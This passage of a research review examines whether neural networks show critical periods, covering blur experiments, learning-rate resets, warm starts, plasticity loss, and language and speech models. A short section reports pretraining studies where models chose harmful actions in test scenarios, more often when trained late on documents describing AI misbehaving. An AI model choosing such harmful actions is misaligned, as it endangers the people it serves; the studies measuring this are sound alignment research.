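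The best evidence for something like the two-pathway race comes from measurements inside the models. Another experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models that had seen more text first had weaker activity in their image-processing layers and gave less weight to image tokens when producing an answer. The researchers call this "vision laziness". It resembles the advantage that an early start gives one pathway in the linear model. But weaker activity does not by itself show that a model has lost useful information, and nobody tested whether longer mixed training would reverse the effect.

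Most of these experiments also don't test the image side of the advice. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on text and visual data together with little or no loss in language performance. But its usual model, like those of Keh and colleagues and the default in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, received images through a network that had already been trained on pictures paired with text and whose weights stayed fixed. So even a model described as trained from scratch contained a separately trained part, and a model given images late in training still had a part that had learned from images earlier.

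Starting from a language model rather than from random weights has had mixed effects in direct comparisons. In *VL-JEPA* (2025), using layers from the language model Llama 3 improved answers to questions about images but gave slightly worse results in classifying videos and finding the video that matches a text. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two starting points over longer training, using models that learned to process images without a pretrained image network. The model that started from random weights needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up on image captions, and up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images.

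Shukor and colleagues report that the jointly trained model caught up with the model trained on text first. If training on text first did permanent harm, the jointly trained model should eventually have overtaken it. They argue that joint training could still take less compute overall, because the language model had already used more than two trillion tokens of text before it was trained on any images. That is a reason to train jointly even if separate training does no lasting damage. However, their main measure was the average error in predicting text, which could miss a specific weakness in combining information from images and text.

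## Raising the learning rate after the deficit

A network trained on blurred images in its early epochs recovers almost completely if the experimenter raises the learning rate when switching to sharp images. Stanisław Pawlak reported this in October 2025 in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, after repeating the blur experiment of Achille and colleagues.

Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch. To match the blur in the original experiment, Pawlak used a pixelating filter from CIFAR-C, a standard set of image corruptions, and set its severity to 9, above the usual range of 1 to 5. Each network then trained on clean images for 160 epochs. When the learning rate kept falling, networks trained on blurred images for longer ended up less accurate, as in the original experiment.

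Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of the clean phase nearly closed the accuracy gap left by blur. Pawlak also trained networks on only 1,000 clean pictures before training them on the full set. Under the falling rate, this reduced accuracy more than blur did, but resetting the rate restored all of the lost accuracy. The size of an accuracy loss is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. The small gap that remained after blur might come from smooth filters in the first layer, but Pawlak did not check whether the reset changed them.

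Resetting the learning rate to a higher value led to better recovery. A reset to 0.001 made recovery worse when the blur had ended at epoch 20 or 40, because it lowered the rate, which would otherwise have been 0.054 or 0.030. Since raising the rate helped and lowering it hurt, the learning rate is one cause of the lasting damage in this experiment.

### Adding up the steps

Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 epochs of sharp pictures, but equal numbers of epochs are not equal amounts of learning if each epoch moves the weights less than the one before. A rough measure of the learning still available is the sum of the learning rates over the clean epochs. If the rate starts at 0.1 and the sharp pictures begin at epoch *t*₀, that sum is

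0.1 · 0.97^*t*₀ · (1 − 0.97¹⁶⁰) / 0.03 ≈ 3.31 · 0.97^*t*₀

| Epoch when sharp pictures begin | Learning rate at that point | Sum over the next 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.16 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 0.05 |

When the blur ended at epoch 100, the learning rates over a network's remaining epochs added up to about 5% of the control network's total. Resetting the rate to 0.1 and letting it fall again restores the full total of 3.31. Achille and colleagues started their main network at 0.05 instead of 0.1, which halves every sum but leaves the proportions the same.

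The sum does not measure how far the weights move, because slopes vary and steps in opposite directions cancel. But the slopes would have to be about 20 times as steep to make up for starting at epoch 100.

The falling learning rate may also partly explain why late blur does little harm. The learning rates over forty epochs of blur sum to 2.35 if the blur starts at epoch 0 but only 0.11 if it starts at epoch 100, so late blur changes the weights little. This does not fully explain why blur starting around epoch 30 did the most damage, since blur from epoch 0 changes the weights more. However, blur from epoch 0 also ends earlier, which leaves more of the training schedule for repair.

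If the learning rate schedule fully explained the critical period, the engineer would have created the period by choosing that schedule. The network would then resemble a child only in the sense that the blogger Scott Alexander described when he compared childhood to learning rate decay.

Experiments on language models support the idea that data have less effect when the learning rate is low. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes experiments on a model with 630 million weights that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The model then trained on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, the model predicted mathematical text better if that text was mixed in early than if it was all saved for the end. When the rate stayed constant,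 saving it for the end worked best. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only near the end.

Lowering the learning rate may also make a model harder to change later, even if the later steps are large enough. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some with a falling rate and some without. They then fine-tuned the models by training them further on examples of good answers. Before fine-tuning, the models without decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with decay. Afterwards they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. Yano and colleagues searched a wide range of fine-tuning rates for each model, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the result. The differences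 are small, but they suggest that the summed step size is not the only thing that matters.

### What the fixed-rate control rules out

Achille and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the schedule. They trained a network at a constant learning rate and concluded that a falling rate could not explain the critical period. They chose a rate of 0.001 because it let the network converge without too much overfitting. This is a fiftieth of their main network's usual starting rate and a hundredth of the ResNet's. Summed over 160 epochs, it comes to 0.16, the same total as the ResNet's schedule from epoch 100 onwards.

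The control does show that lasting harm doesn't require a falling learning rate. The learning rate summed over training on sharp pictures was the same for every network, however long the blur had lasted, and the networks that began this training from random weights did better. Early blur must therefore leave a network with weights that are a worse starting point than random ones, at least when the network can take only small steps.

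But the control doesn't show whether a deprived network would have recovered at an ordinary rate. Holding the rate at 0.05 or 0.1 would be a poor test, because large steps usually stop a network from settling on precise weights. Pawlak avoids this problem by raising the rate and then lowering it again. Most of the damage disappears under that schedule, so Achille and colleagues go too far in saying that no amount of further training can overcome the deficit.

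Two of the three researchers soon reported, in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), that test error at a constant rate of 0.001 was almost twice that of networks with a falling rate. They called this fixed-rate control inconclusive and thought a carefully tuned constant rate might both reach normal accuracy and show a critical period. Achille and colleagues' experiments on depth also used a rate of 0.001, so the finding that blur does more harm in deeper networks may not hold at higher rates.

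### Training as cooling

Garrett Baker has suggested a possible reason why small steps might trap a network, which he discussed with the user kave in a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong. In his explanation, training resembles slow cooling. A small batch of pictures gives only a rough estimate of the slope, so the weights jitter as they descend, like particles in a warm liquid. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) explains that the "temperature" of this jitter is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the variance of the noise.

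Baker imagined two regions of weights, one that suits blurred pictures and one that also captures fine detail. A network can move between them only while it is hot. In physics, particles cross a barrier of height *B* at temperature *T* at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−*B*/*T*). If *B* is 1, lowering *T* from 0.5 to 0.05 makes crossings about 65 million times rarer. On this account, a network's critical period ends when crossings become too rare, and resetting the learning rate reheats the network.

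Baker drew the idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory compares regions of weights by their free energy:

*F* = *n* · *β* · *L* + *λ* · log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the lowest loss in the region and *β* is the inverse temperature. The learning coefficient *λ* is roughly the complexity of the region's solutions. A network that can move freely between regions spends most of its time in the one with the lowest *F*.

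Suppose one region has a loss of 0.02 and a *λ* of 50, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a *λ* of 100. With 50,000 examples and a *β* of 1, their free energies are about 1,541 and 1,582, so the simpler region is favoured. With a *β* of 2, they are about 2,541 and 2,082, so the more complex region is favoured. Cooling raises *β*, so it should favour solutions with a higher *λ*. Baker found that the estimated *λ* rose as the blurred phase grew longer and levelled off when final accuracy did, and called this weak evidence for the theory.

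The theory also predicts that smaller batches will make the critical period end later, because their noisier estimates keep the network hot for longer. Baker thought common sense suggested the opposite, since a network with smaller batches makes more adjustments per epoch and so should reach each stage of training in fewer epochs. kave bet Baker $10, at even odds, that batches of 64 instead of 128 would make the critical period end later.

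The first run with batches of 64 took nine hours and showed no clear end to the critical period. Baker later advised ignoring it, because an attempt to make the code more efficient during the run had disturbed the settings that produced the effect. With the old code and batches of 64, accuracy fell to about 77% when the blur lasted between 120 and 160 epochs. With batches of 128, it had fallen that far when the blur lasted between 80 and 100.

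This result fits the cooling account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which recovery depends on the sum of the remaining training steps. Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps per epoch, from 391 to 782. If the learning rate falls by 3% per epoch, as in the original experiment, the network has the same total left for recovery about 23 epochs later, because 0.97²³ is about one half. The observed delay was somewhere between 20 and 80 epochs. A better test would change the noise while keeping the number and size of the steps the same.

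Cooling could also explain a critical period at a constant learning rate, because the noise shrinks as a network fits its training images. But the harm grows smoothly, which is evidence against a single barrier, as it was against a single bad valley. The explanation would need many regions, or many small barriers, to produce such a curve.

### Which early pictures do the most harm

Pawlak also tested 17 kinds of corruption at severity 5, letting the learning rate fall without a reset.

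| Loss of final accuracy | Corruption of the early pictures |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Changed brightness, stronger colours, spatter |
| Under 2 percentage points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
| Over 2 percentage points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, speckle noise, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, glass blur |

How the corruptions rank by harm depends on their severity. At level 5, Gaussian noise did more harm than pixelation or Gaussian blur after 140 epochs, but at level 9 it did the least harm of the three. Pawlak attributes this to the loss of medium and fine detail, which severe pixelation and blur remove but noise only disturbs. The effect on detail does not fully explain the grouping, because impulse noise and speckle noise both disturb fine detail but fall into different groups. Pawlak expects that even more severe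 corruption would eventually do less harm, because an image with no information left is much like the white noise that did less damage than blur in the original experiment.

Pawlak then corrupted only the pictures in one, two or five of the ten categories. The networks later confused the affected categories with the clean ones, often assigning clean pictures to an affected category, but did not show this confusion among the categories that had been clean throughout. An engineer could easily miss this fault because overall accuracy can remain high. Pawlak concludes that raising the learning rate repairs this damage less well, but gives no figure for the difference. If that holds up, raising the rate works best when the whole training set has improved, which is also when an engineer is most likely to notice that something was wrong.

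### Warm starts

Training first on a small enough set of clean pictures did more harm than any corruption Pawlak tried. This connects critical periods with warm-starting, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data instead of starting again from random weights. A company that receives new data every day would like to train this way. But Ash and Adams found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) that a warm-started network may fit all its training pictures and still do worse on new ones than a network started from random weights.

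Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 pictures and then on all of them. With the Adam optimizer, it reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the pictures from the start. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Even a few epochs on half the pictures lowered the final accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose loss has no separate local minima, lost less than one percentage point.

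These experiments used a fixed learning rate of 0.001. When Ash and Adams tried rates of up to 0.1, some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had apparently forgotten the first round of training.

Pawlak's reset may work in the same way. A reset network gets the same 160 epochs and the same starting rate as a fresh one, so its final accuracy does not show whether training repaired its early learning or replaced it. Measuring how quickly each network reaches a given accuracy would help distinguish the two, because a repaired network should get there sooner than a fresh one.

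Ash and Adams found a remedy that takes less computation and called it "shrink and perturb". Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. This closed the gap, and the networks still learned faster than networks that started from random weights.

Shrinking the weights can act like raising the learning rate. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals so that doubling the weights before them leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the weights then halves the slope, and the resulting step is also being applied to weights twice as large, so its relative effect is a quarter of what it was. The effective learning rate is therefore

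*η* / ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights grow during training, the effective rate falls even when the engineer holds *η* constant. The main network of Achille and colleagues had normalisation layers, so its fixed rate of 0.001 may not have been fixed in this sense.

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on warm starts. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. When they reset the learning rate and kept the weights from growing, all the networks reached the same final accuracy. Resetting the rate worked less well when the weights could grow. The last layer's learning rate made no noticeable difference as long as the earlier layers kept theirs, which suggests that recovery depends on changing the features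 the network detects.

In another experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 117. It memorised the training examples but failed on new ones. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it learn the general rule, even after several hundred thousand steps at a lower rate, but raising it only to 0.001 did not. The same rate affects different networks differently, but the result shows that a network can seem permanently unable to learn after a small increase when a larger one would work.

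### When weight decay has to start

Regularisation, a family of methods that help a network do well on new data, also works best early in training. Golatkar and colleagues studied two of these methods on CIFAR-10: weight decay, and data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training pictures. A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. If weight decay began at epoch 50, the error was about 7%, no better than with no weight decay at all. Stopping either method after about epoch 100 barely raised the error.

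They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, starting at different ages. This raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at epoch 0, by 1.39 at epoch 25 and by 0.24 at epoch 50. Data augmentation helped about equally at most ages. Golatkar and colleagues argue that the networks were not stuck, because their weights kept changing after weight decay began, even though accuracy did not improve.

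The learning rate schedule complicates this result too. In their experiments, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so at epoch 50 it had only 22% of its original strength. They found a similar pattern when the rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 60 and then dropped tenfold, but weight decay that began at epoch 50 still had only ten epochs at the full rate. They did not try raising the rate when they introduced weight decay late.

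Weight decay keeps the weights small, which raises the effective learning rate. Among these networks, the average effective rate over the first 100 epochs correlated at 0.96 with final accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100. Peak Fisher information also correlated with accuracy, at 0.92. But in the blur experiments, the impaired networks had more Fisher information than healthy ones, so a high value does not reliably indicate either good or bad training.

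Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, used the early benefit of augmentation to shorten training. They trained networks on three altered copies of each picture and tracked how far the weights had turned away from their random starting values. Once this turning slowed to a set pace, they cut the number of copies. Training took up to 59.67% less time, with a negligible loss of accuracy. This method is useful for finding when augmentation is no longer worth the computing time, but a network that no longer benefits from extra copies may still be able to learn something new.

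### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning after long training on many tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. Plasticity here means how well a network performs after a fixed amount of training on something new. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is a loss of performance on old tasks. It also differs from the harm done by blur or a warm start, which needs only one change of data and can appear after a few dozen epochs.

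Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two categories of ImageNet pictures after 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures. Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the network did about as well as a linear network, or worse, at all three constant learning rates they show.

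Resetting the learning rate did not prevent the problem in their second experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on five categories of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. With each addition, they reset the rate to 0.1 and lowered it again over the next 200 epochs. The network at first did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories, but it began to fall behind after 40 categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A reset that repairs one early deficit may not be enough after 20 rounds of training.

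Part of the reason may be that some units stop responding to almost any input. The slope for such a unit's weights is zero or close to it, so raising the learning rate has little or no effect on them. *SingularClip* (2026) describes these dormant units as one cause of plasticity loss, alongside a falling effective learning rate and, in methods such as Adam, outdated averages of the slopes from earlier tasks. Raising the learning rate directly addresses only the falling effective rate.

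Dohare and colleagues dealt with dormant units using a method they call continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one unit every 200 weight updates. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights and the shrink-and-perturb method also worked.

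Abrupt task changes may exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less of it when one task changed gradually into the next. But *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) also found plasticity loss when the data did not change.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, a ninth language. For every language, they returned the learning rate to the same constant value and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of earlier gradients, so neither a falling learning rate nor outdated averages can explain the results.

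Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in models with 5 million and 12 million weights, but after the seventh in one with 83 million. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. It predicts that a model with a billion weights would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, though the largest model they tested had only 314 million weights.

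Three of the smaller models declined in the same way when they trained on a mix of all eight languages throughout. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined growing weights, dormant units and faults in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate one token to another, as possible causes. None consistently matched the decline. For example, the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse after its share of dormant units had stopped rising.

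## Language and speech models: what early training data leave behind

Language is the other standard example of a human critical period, because the age at which people start or stop hearing a language affects how well they know it later. People who begin a second language after childhood seldom acquire a native accent and tend to do worse on tests of grammar. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but children adopted abroad can seem to lose it completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) describes Korean-born adoptees in France who did not recognise Korean at all, though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Yet some adoptees with no memory of their first language still respond to its sounds differently from people who never heard it.

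Researchers disagree about the cause, much as they do for vision. Some think the brain becomes less plastic on a biological timetable. Others think learning one language fixes connections in place and so makes the next one harder to learn. Language models have no biological timetable, so Constantinescu and colleagues used them to test whether learning alone produces the effect.

### A second language, early or late

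They trained two kinds of transformer from random weights, GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens. Each had roughly 130 million weights. In the main experiments, a model received 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish, and made at least six passes through each. They varied the order of the languages and measured how well the model predicted English text, how often it gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one, and how well it did on language tasks after fine-tuning.

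| Training order | Human counterpart | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than with one after the other | Kept |
| One, then only the other | Emigrant who never hears the first language again | Slightly better than with both from the start | Almost entirely lost |
| One, then both | Emigrant who still uses the first language | Better in RoBERTa and worse in GPT-2 than with one after the other | Kept |
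| One, then only the other, with a penalty for changing important weights | Emigrant with a less plastic brain | Much worse | Partly kept |

Starting the second language late did not make the models worse at it. When the experimenters extended training to 48 passes per language, the late learners and the bilingual models did about equally well in the second language, and the late learners still lost much of their first. People who start a second language late learn it less well but keep their first language.

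Late learning may have worked so well partly because the models forgot their first language. By the end, a late learner could use all its weights for English, while a bilingual model had to handle two languages. Constantinescu and colleagues also restarted the learning rate when the second language began. A similar restart repaired most of the damage from early blur in image networks, so theirs might have hidden a critical period, as they acknowledge.

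Their result is still a counterexample to the claim that every successful learner develops a critical period, if the models count as successful. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for people. The result is only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, because people differ from these models in many other ways.

To imitate a loss of plasticity, the experimenters used elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for the first language:

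loss = second-language loss + *λ* · Σ *F*ᵢ · (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of a weight at the end of first-language training, *w*ᵢ is its current value, *F*ᵢ is its Fisher information and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 20, moving a weight 0.1 from *v*ᵢ adds 2 to the loss if its Fisher information is 10, and 0.002 if it is 0.01. Plasticity here means how freely the weights can change.

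With this penalty, the models kept part of their first language and learned the second badly. The formula nearly guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that brains work this way, but it does show that a single change can produce both human effects together. Keeping the first language at full strength raised the second-language loss by about 1.5, which means the model gave the right token a probability about 4.5 times lower on average. The strength of the penalty also has to suit the model. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026), a penalty with a *λ* of 20 reduced the change in important weights by only about 6% in a much smaller GPT-2.

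Speech models gave similar results. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained a network called HuBERT on recordings of parents talking to young children. Each model trained on one language for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on another for 120,000. They tested whether the models could tell apart English sound sequences that differ in one sound, such as "dig" and "dog". Models that began English later generally did better on this test, and models that had trained longer on English as a first language lost more of this ability after switching to the second.

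However, no model that began with another language did as well as one trained only on English, and the gap was largest when the first phase was short. The early data may have done lasting harm, but the training method could also explain the result. HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier version of the network produces. In the second phase, those labels came from a network trained only on the first language, which probably produced poor labels if it had barely been trained. That could also explain why a longer first phase seemed to help.

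### Speech models that imitate adoption

Some of the human evidence that a lost language leaves traces comes from brain scans. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (*Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, 2015) studied 21 girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China at 6 to 25 months. The girls were about 14 on average and spoke only French, but their brain activity resembled that of 12 girls who spoke both French and Chinese more than that of 10 girls who had never been exposed to Chinese. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (*Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, 2021) also found that adoptees stayed unusually sensitive to sounds of their birth language.

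These traces do not always help. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* cites a study in which adoptees from Korea who had been learning Korean for about two years perceived its sounds no better than their classmates did.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested whether ordinary learning could leave such traces. They trained speech-recognition networks on English, French or German, using about 1,000 hours of speech per language. After 3,400 to 8,400 weight updates, long before training had levelled off, they abruptly switched the training to another language. Each network had a 12-layer encoder, which processed the sound, and a decoder, which produced the text.

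In the main example, a network's training switched from German to French. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text dropped to 25.9%, about what the decoder achieved with scrambled input. Its accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

The experimenters measured this loss of German by connecting the changing encoder to the old German decoder. A low score shows that the old decoder can no longer use the encoder's output. The loss may be less complete than it sounds, because the encoder may still contain information about German in a different form. Similarly, a deprived eye can keep connections to the cortex that have little effect while the other eye is working.

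Plantinga and colleagues looked for this information in each layer by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier on the layer's output to identify phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. The switched networks' advantage over networks never trained on the first language was largest in layers 1 to 4. It shrank in layers 5 to 8, where phonemes were easiest to identify, and disappeared in the layers above.

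They also compared how networks responded to 500 German recordings. For each network, they calculated how similar its responses to each pair of recordings were, then checked how closely these patterns agreed between networks. In the lowest four layers, a trace of German remained throughout French training. Two networks trained on the same language agreed more closely than a German and a French network did, and the trace was about 8.3% of that difference. The figure was 6.3% for a control network trained on English and then French, without any German. Since the margins of error overlap, much of the trace may reflect features that English and German share.

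Relearning provided better evidence of a memory specific to German. The German-to-French network reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had heard only French, and in 12.8% fewer than the English-to-French control, so the control was less than 2% faster than the French-only network. The comparison of recordings had found similar traces in the two switched networks, yet they relearned at different speeds, so that comparison probably misses most of what makes relearning faster. When the experimenters swapped layers between the German-to-French and French-only networks, swapping the lowest four reduced the advantage most.

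### Testing the claim about maturation

Plantinga and colleagues argue that learning from the bottom up can produce critical-period effects without biological maturation. On their account, higher layers come to depend on the features that lower layers detect, so changing those features late would disrupt the higher layers. They add that their results limit what a theory of maturation has to explain but do not rule out a role for biology.

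The relearning result supports part of this claim. An artificial network, which has no maturing brain, can lose the ability to use a language and still relearn it faster, so faster relearning in adoptees is not by itself evidence of a biological window.

But the experiment does not show that the exposure had to come early, because every switched network was trained first on the language it later lost, and the experimenters varied only the length of that training. A test for a critical period would also give some networks the same amount of German in the middle of their French training. If those networks relearned German just as quickly, the effect would be ordinary memory. People of any age relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the nineteenth century.

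The learning rate is a further complication. The experimenters sensibly left out the usual late decline, so that a falling rate could not preserve the traces. But they kept a warm-up in which the rate rose steadily over the first 12,000 updates, and every switch took place during it. The rate had reached 28% of its final value after 3,400 updates and 70% after 8,400. The networks therefore took larger steps after the switch than before it, which makes the survival of the traces more impressive. The rising rate also means that plasticity was not fixed, contrary to Plantinga and colleagues' description, if plasticity means how far each step can move the weights.

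The warm-up also complicates their finding that the trace nearly doubled when first-language training increased from 3,400 to 5,000 updates. When the learning rate rises steadily, the sum of the rates grows with the square of the number of updates, so it more than doubled too (5² / 3.4² ≈ 2.2). The early increase may therefore reflect more learning rather than an especially sensitive age, although the sum cannot explain why the trace then peaked and slowly declined.

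The study also does not reproduce the better-known part of the human critical period, the difficulty of learning a new language late. The networks learned their second language almost perfectly, as young adoptees do, but the experimenters did not test much later switches. Constantinescu and colleagues and Koga and colleagues tested later switches and found no such difficulty. The early experience also left a benefit rather than the impairment caused by closing a kitten's eye.

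### Longer pretraining, easier damage

Engineers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Several recent experiments vary how long pretraining lasts or when particular data enter it. None of them degrades a model's early input and then restores it, so they test the effects of training order rather than the analogy with monocular deprivation.

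In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, saved at different points during pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was about 2% worse on several standard tests. They saw no such reversal in a model with 7 billion weights over the same range.

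This might look like a window closing, but the longer-trained models were easier to damage, not harder to change. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. A simple linear network suggests why. Like the two-pathway model, it learns strong features first, and learning one of strength *σ* reduces the error by *σ*². But each new feature gives noise something else to disturb, so the expected error after noise changes by roughly

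(2*d**γ*² − *σ*) · *σ*

where *d* is the number of inputs and *γ*² is the variance of the noise. If 2*d**γ*² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 changes the error by −6, a large improvement. Learning one of strength 0.5 changes it by +0.25, so the network would have been better off without it. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the damage mainly to the falling learning rate. Suppose the loss has curvature *h* at its lowest point. A step at learning rate *η* then multiplies a weight's distance from that point by 1 − *ηh*, so the weight moves further away with every step if *h* exceeds 2/*η*. A network can therefore settle only where *h* is below 20 at a rate of 0.1, or below 200 at a rate of 0.01. Lowering the rate lets the network settle where the loss curves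 more sharply, so later changes to the weights do more harm.

In two models whose learning rate stayed constant before falling, they found that sensitivity to noise stayed level and then rose sharply when the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3, fine-tuning began to erase more of the model's abilities at the same point. This fits what Yano and colleagues found earlier, that models without learning rate decay did slightly better after fine-tuning. But the length of pretraining may matter too. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero every time in their small models, and longer training still increased sensitivity. A longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of training length from that of learning rate decay.

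A low learning rate therefore protects what a model has learned only while the rate stays low. If an engineer raises it for fine-tuning, the same steps can do more damage than they would have earlier in training. This effect differs from the loss of plasticity that can occur when networks are trained on a long series of tasks.

There is some evidence that later training cannot make up for missing early data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tested whether intensive fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning would let a model catch up with models that had seen such examples during pretraining. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a benefit of pretraining on these examples that later training could not fully replace. But pretraining and fine-tuning usually also differ in learning rate and in the amount of other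 data included. A better test for a critical period would add the same examples at different points in pretraining.

### When to add safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came closer to such a test. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and added safety data from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before the safety data were added, the models saw only text rated safe. The safety data included refusals of harmful requests and harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers. For some models, they also marked harmful passages with a special token, which let a filtered search discard continuations that seemed likely to lead to it.

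| Test | Starting point with the safest results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary output, before or after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary output, after fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% |
| Filtered search, at the same three stages | 0% |
| Filtered search, against text optimised to defeat safeguards | 20% or 60% |

Models that started on safety data earlier also received more of it, so the comparison does not isolate timing. But the amount alone cannot explain why models that started later, with less data, were often safer. If there were a critical period for learning safe behaviour, models that started at 60% should have been consistently less safe.

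Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found an even stronger effect of late data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. Before fine-tuning, a model that saw these documents throughout training chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them.

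After fine-tuning, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the harmful action in 13.2% of cases. A model given about a tenth as many, all in the final 1% of its training, did so in 15.2%. Late data were similarly influential when the documents described AI systems behaving badly. When these documents were spread throughout training, the fine-tuned model was less likely to choose harmful actions than one trained without them, but adding them only late could cause a lasting increase in harmful choices. Each version was trained only once, and two-choice questions are a limited test of behaviour.

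### Too much or too little

These language models usually retain less of what they learned early than people do. An adult who emigrates keeps a first language without practice, but the models needed continued exposure or a penalty on changing their weights to keep theirs. The speech networks' faster relearning shows that they do not lose everything, but a 14% saving is small compared with the loss of a working language. The main risk for an engineer is therefore that later training will erase useful abilities or safeguards.

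Image networks seem to have the opposite problem, since early blur can impair them long after the images become sharp. Part of the contrast may come from the learning rate. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted it for the second language, and in the speech study the rate was still rising at the switch, whereas the image networks that failed to recover had a falling or very low rate. An experimenter could test how much this matters by changing the language partway through a single falling schedule.

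## Where the comparison misleads about plasticity

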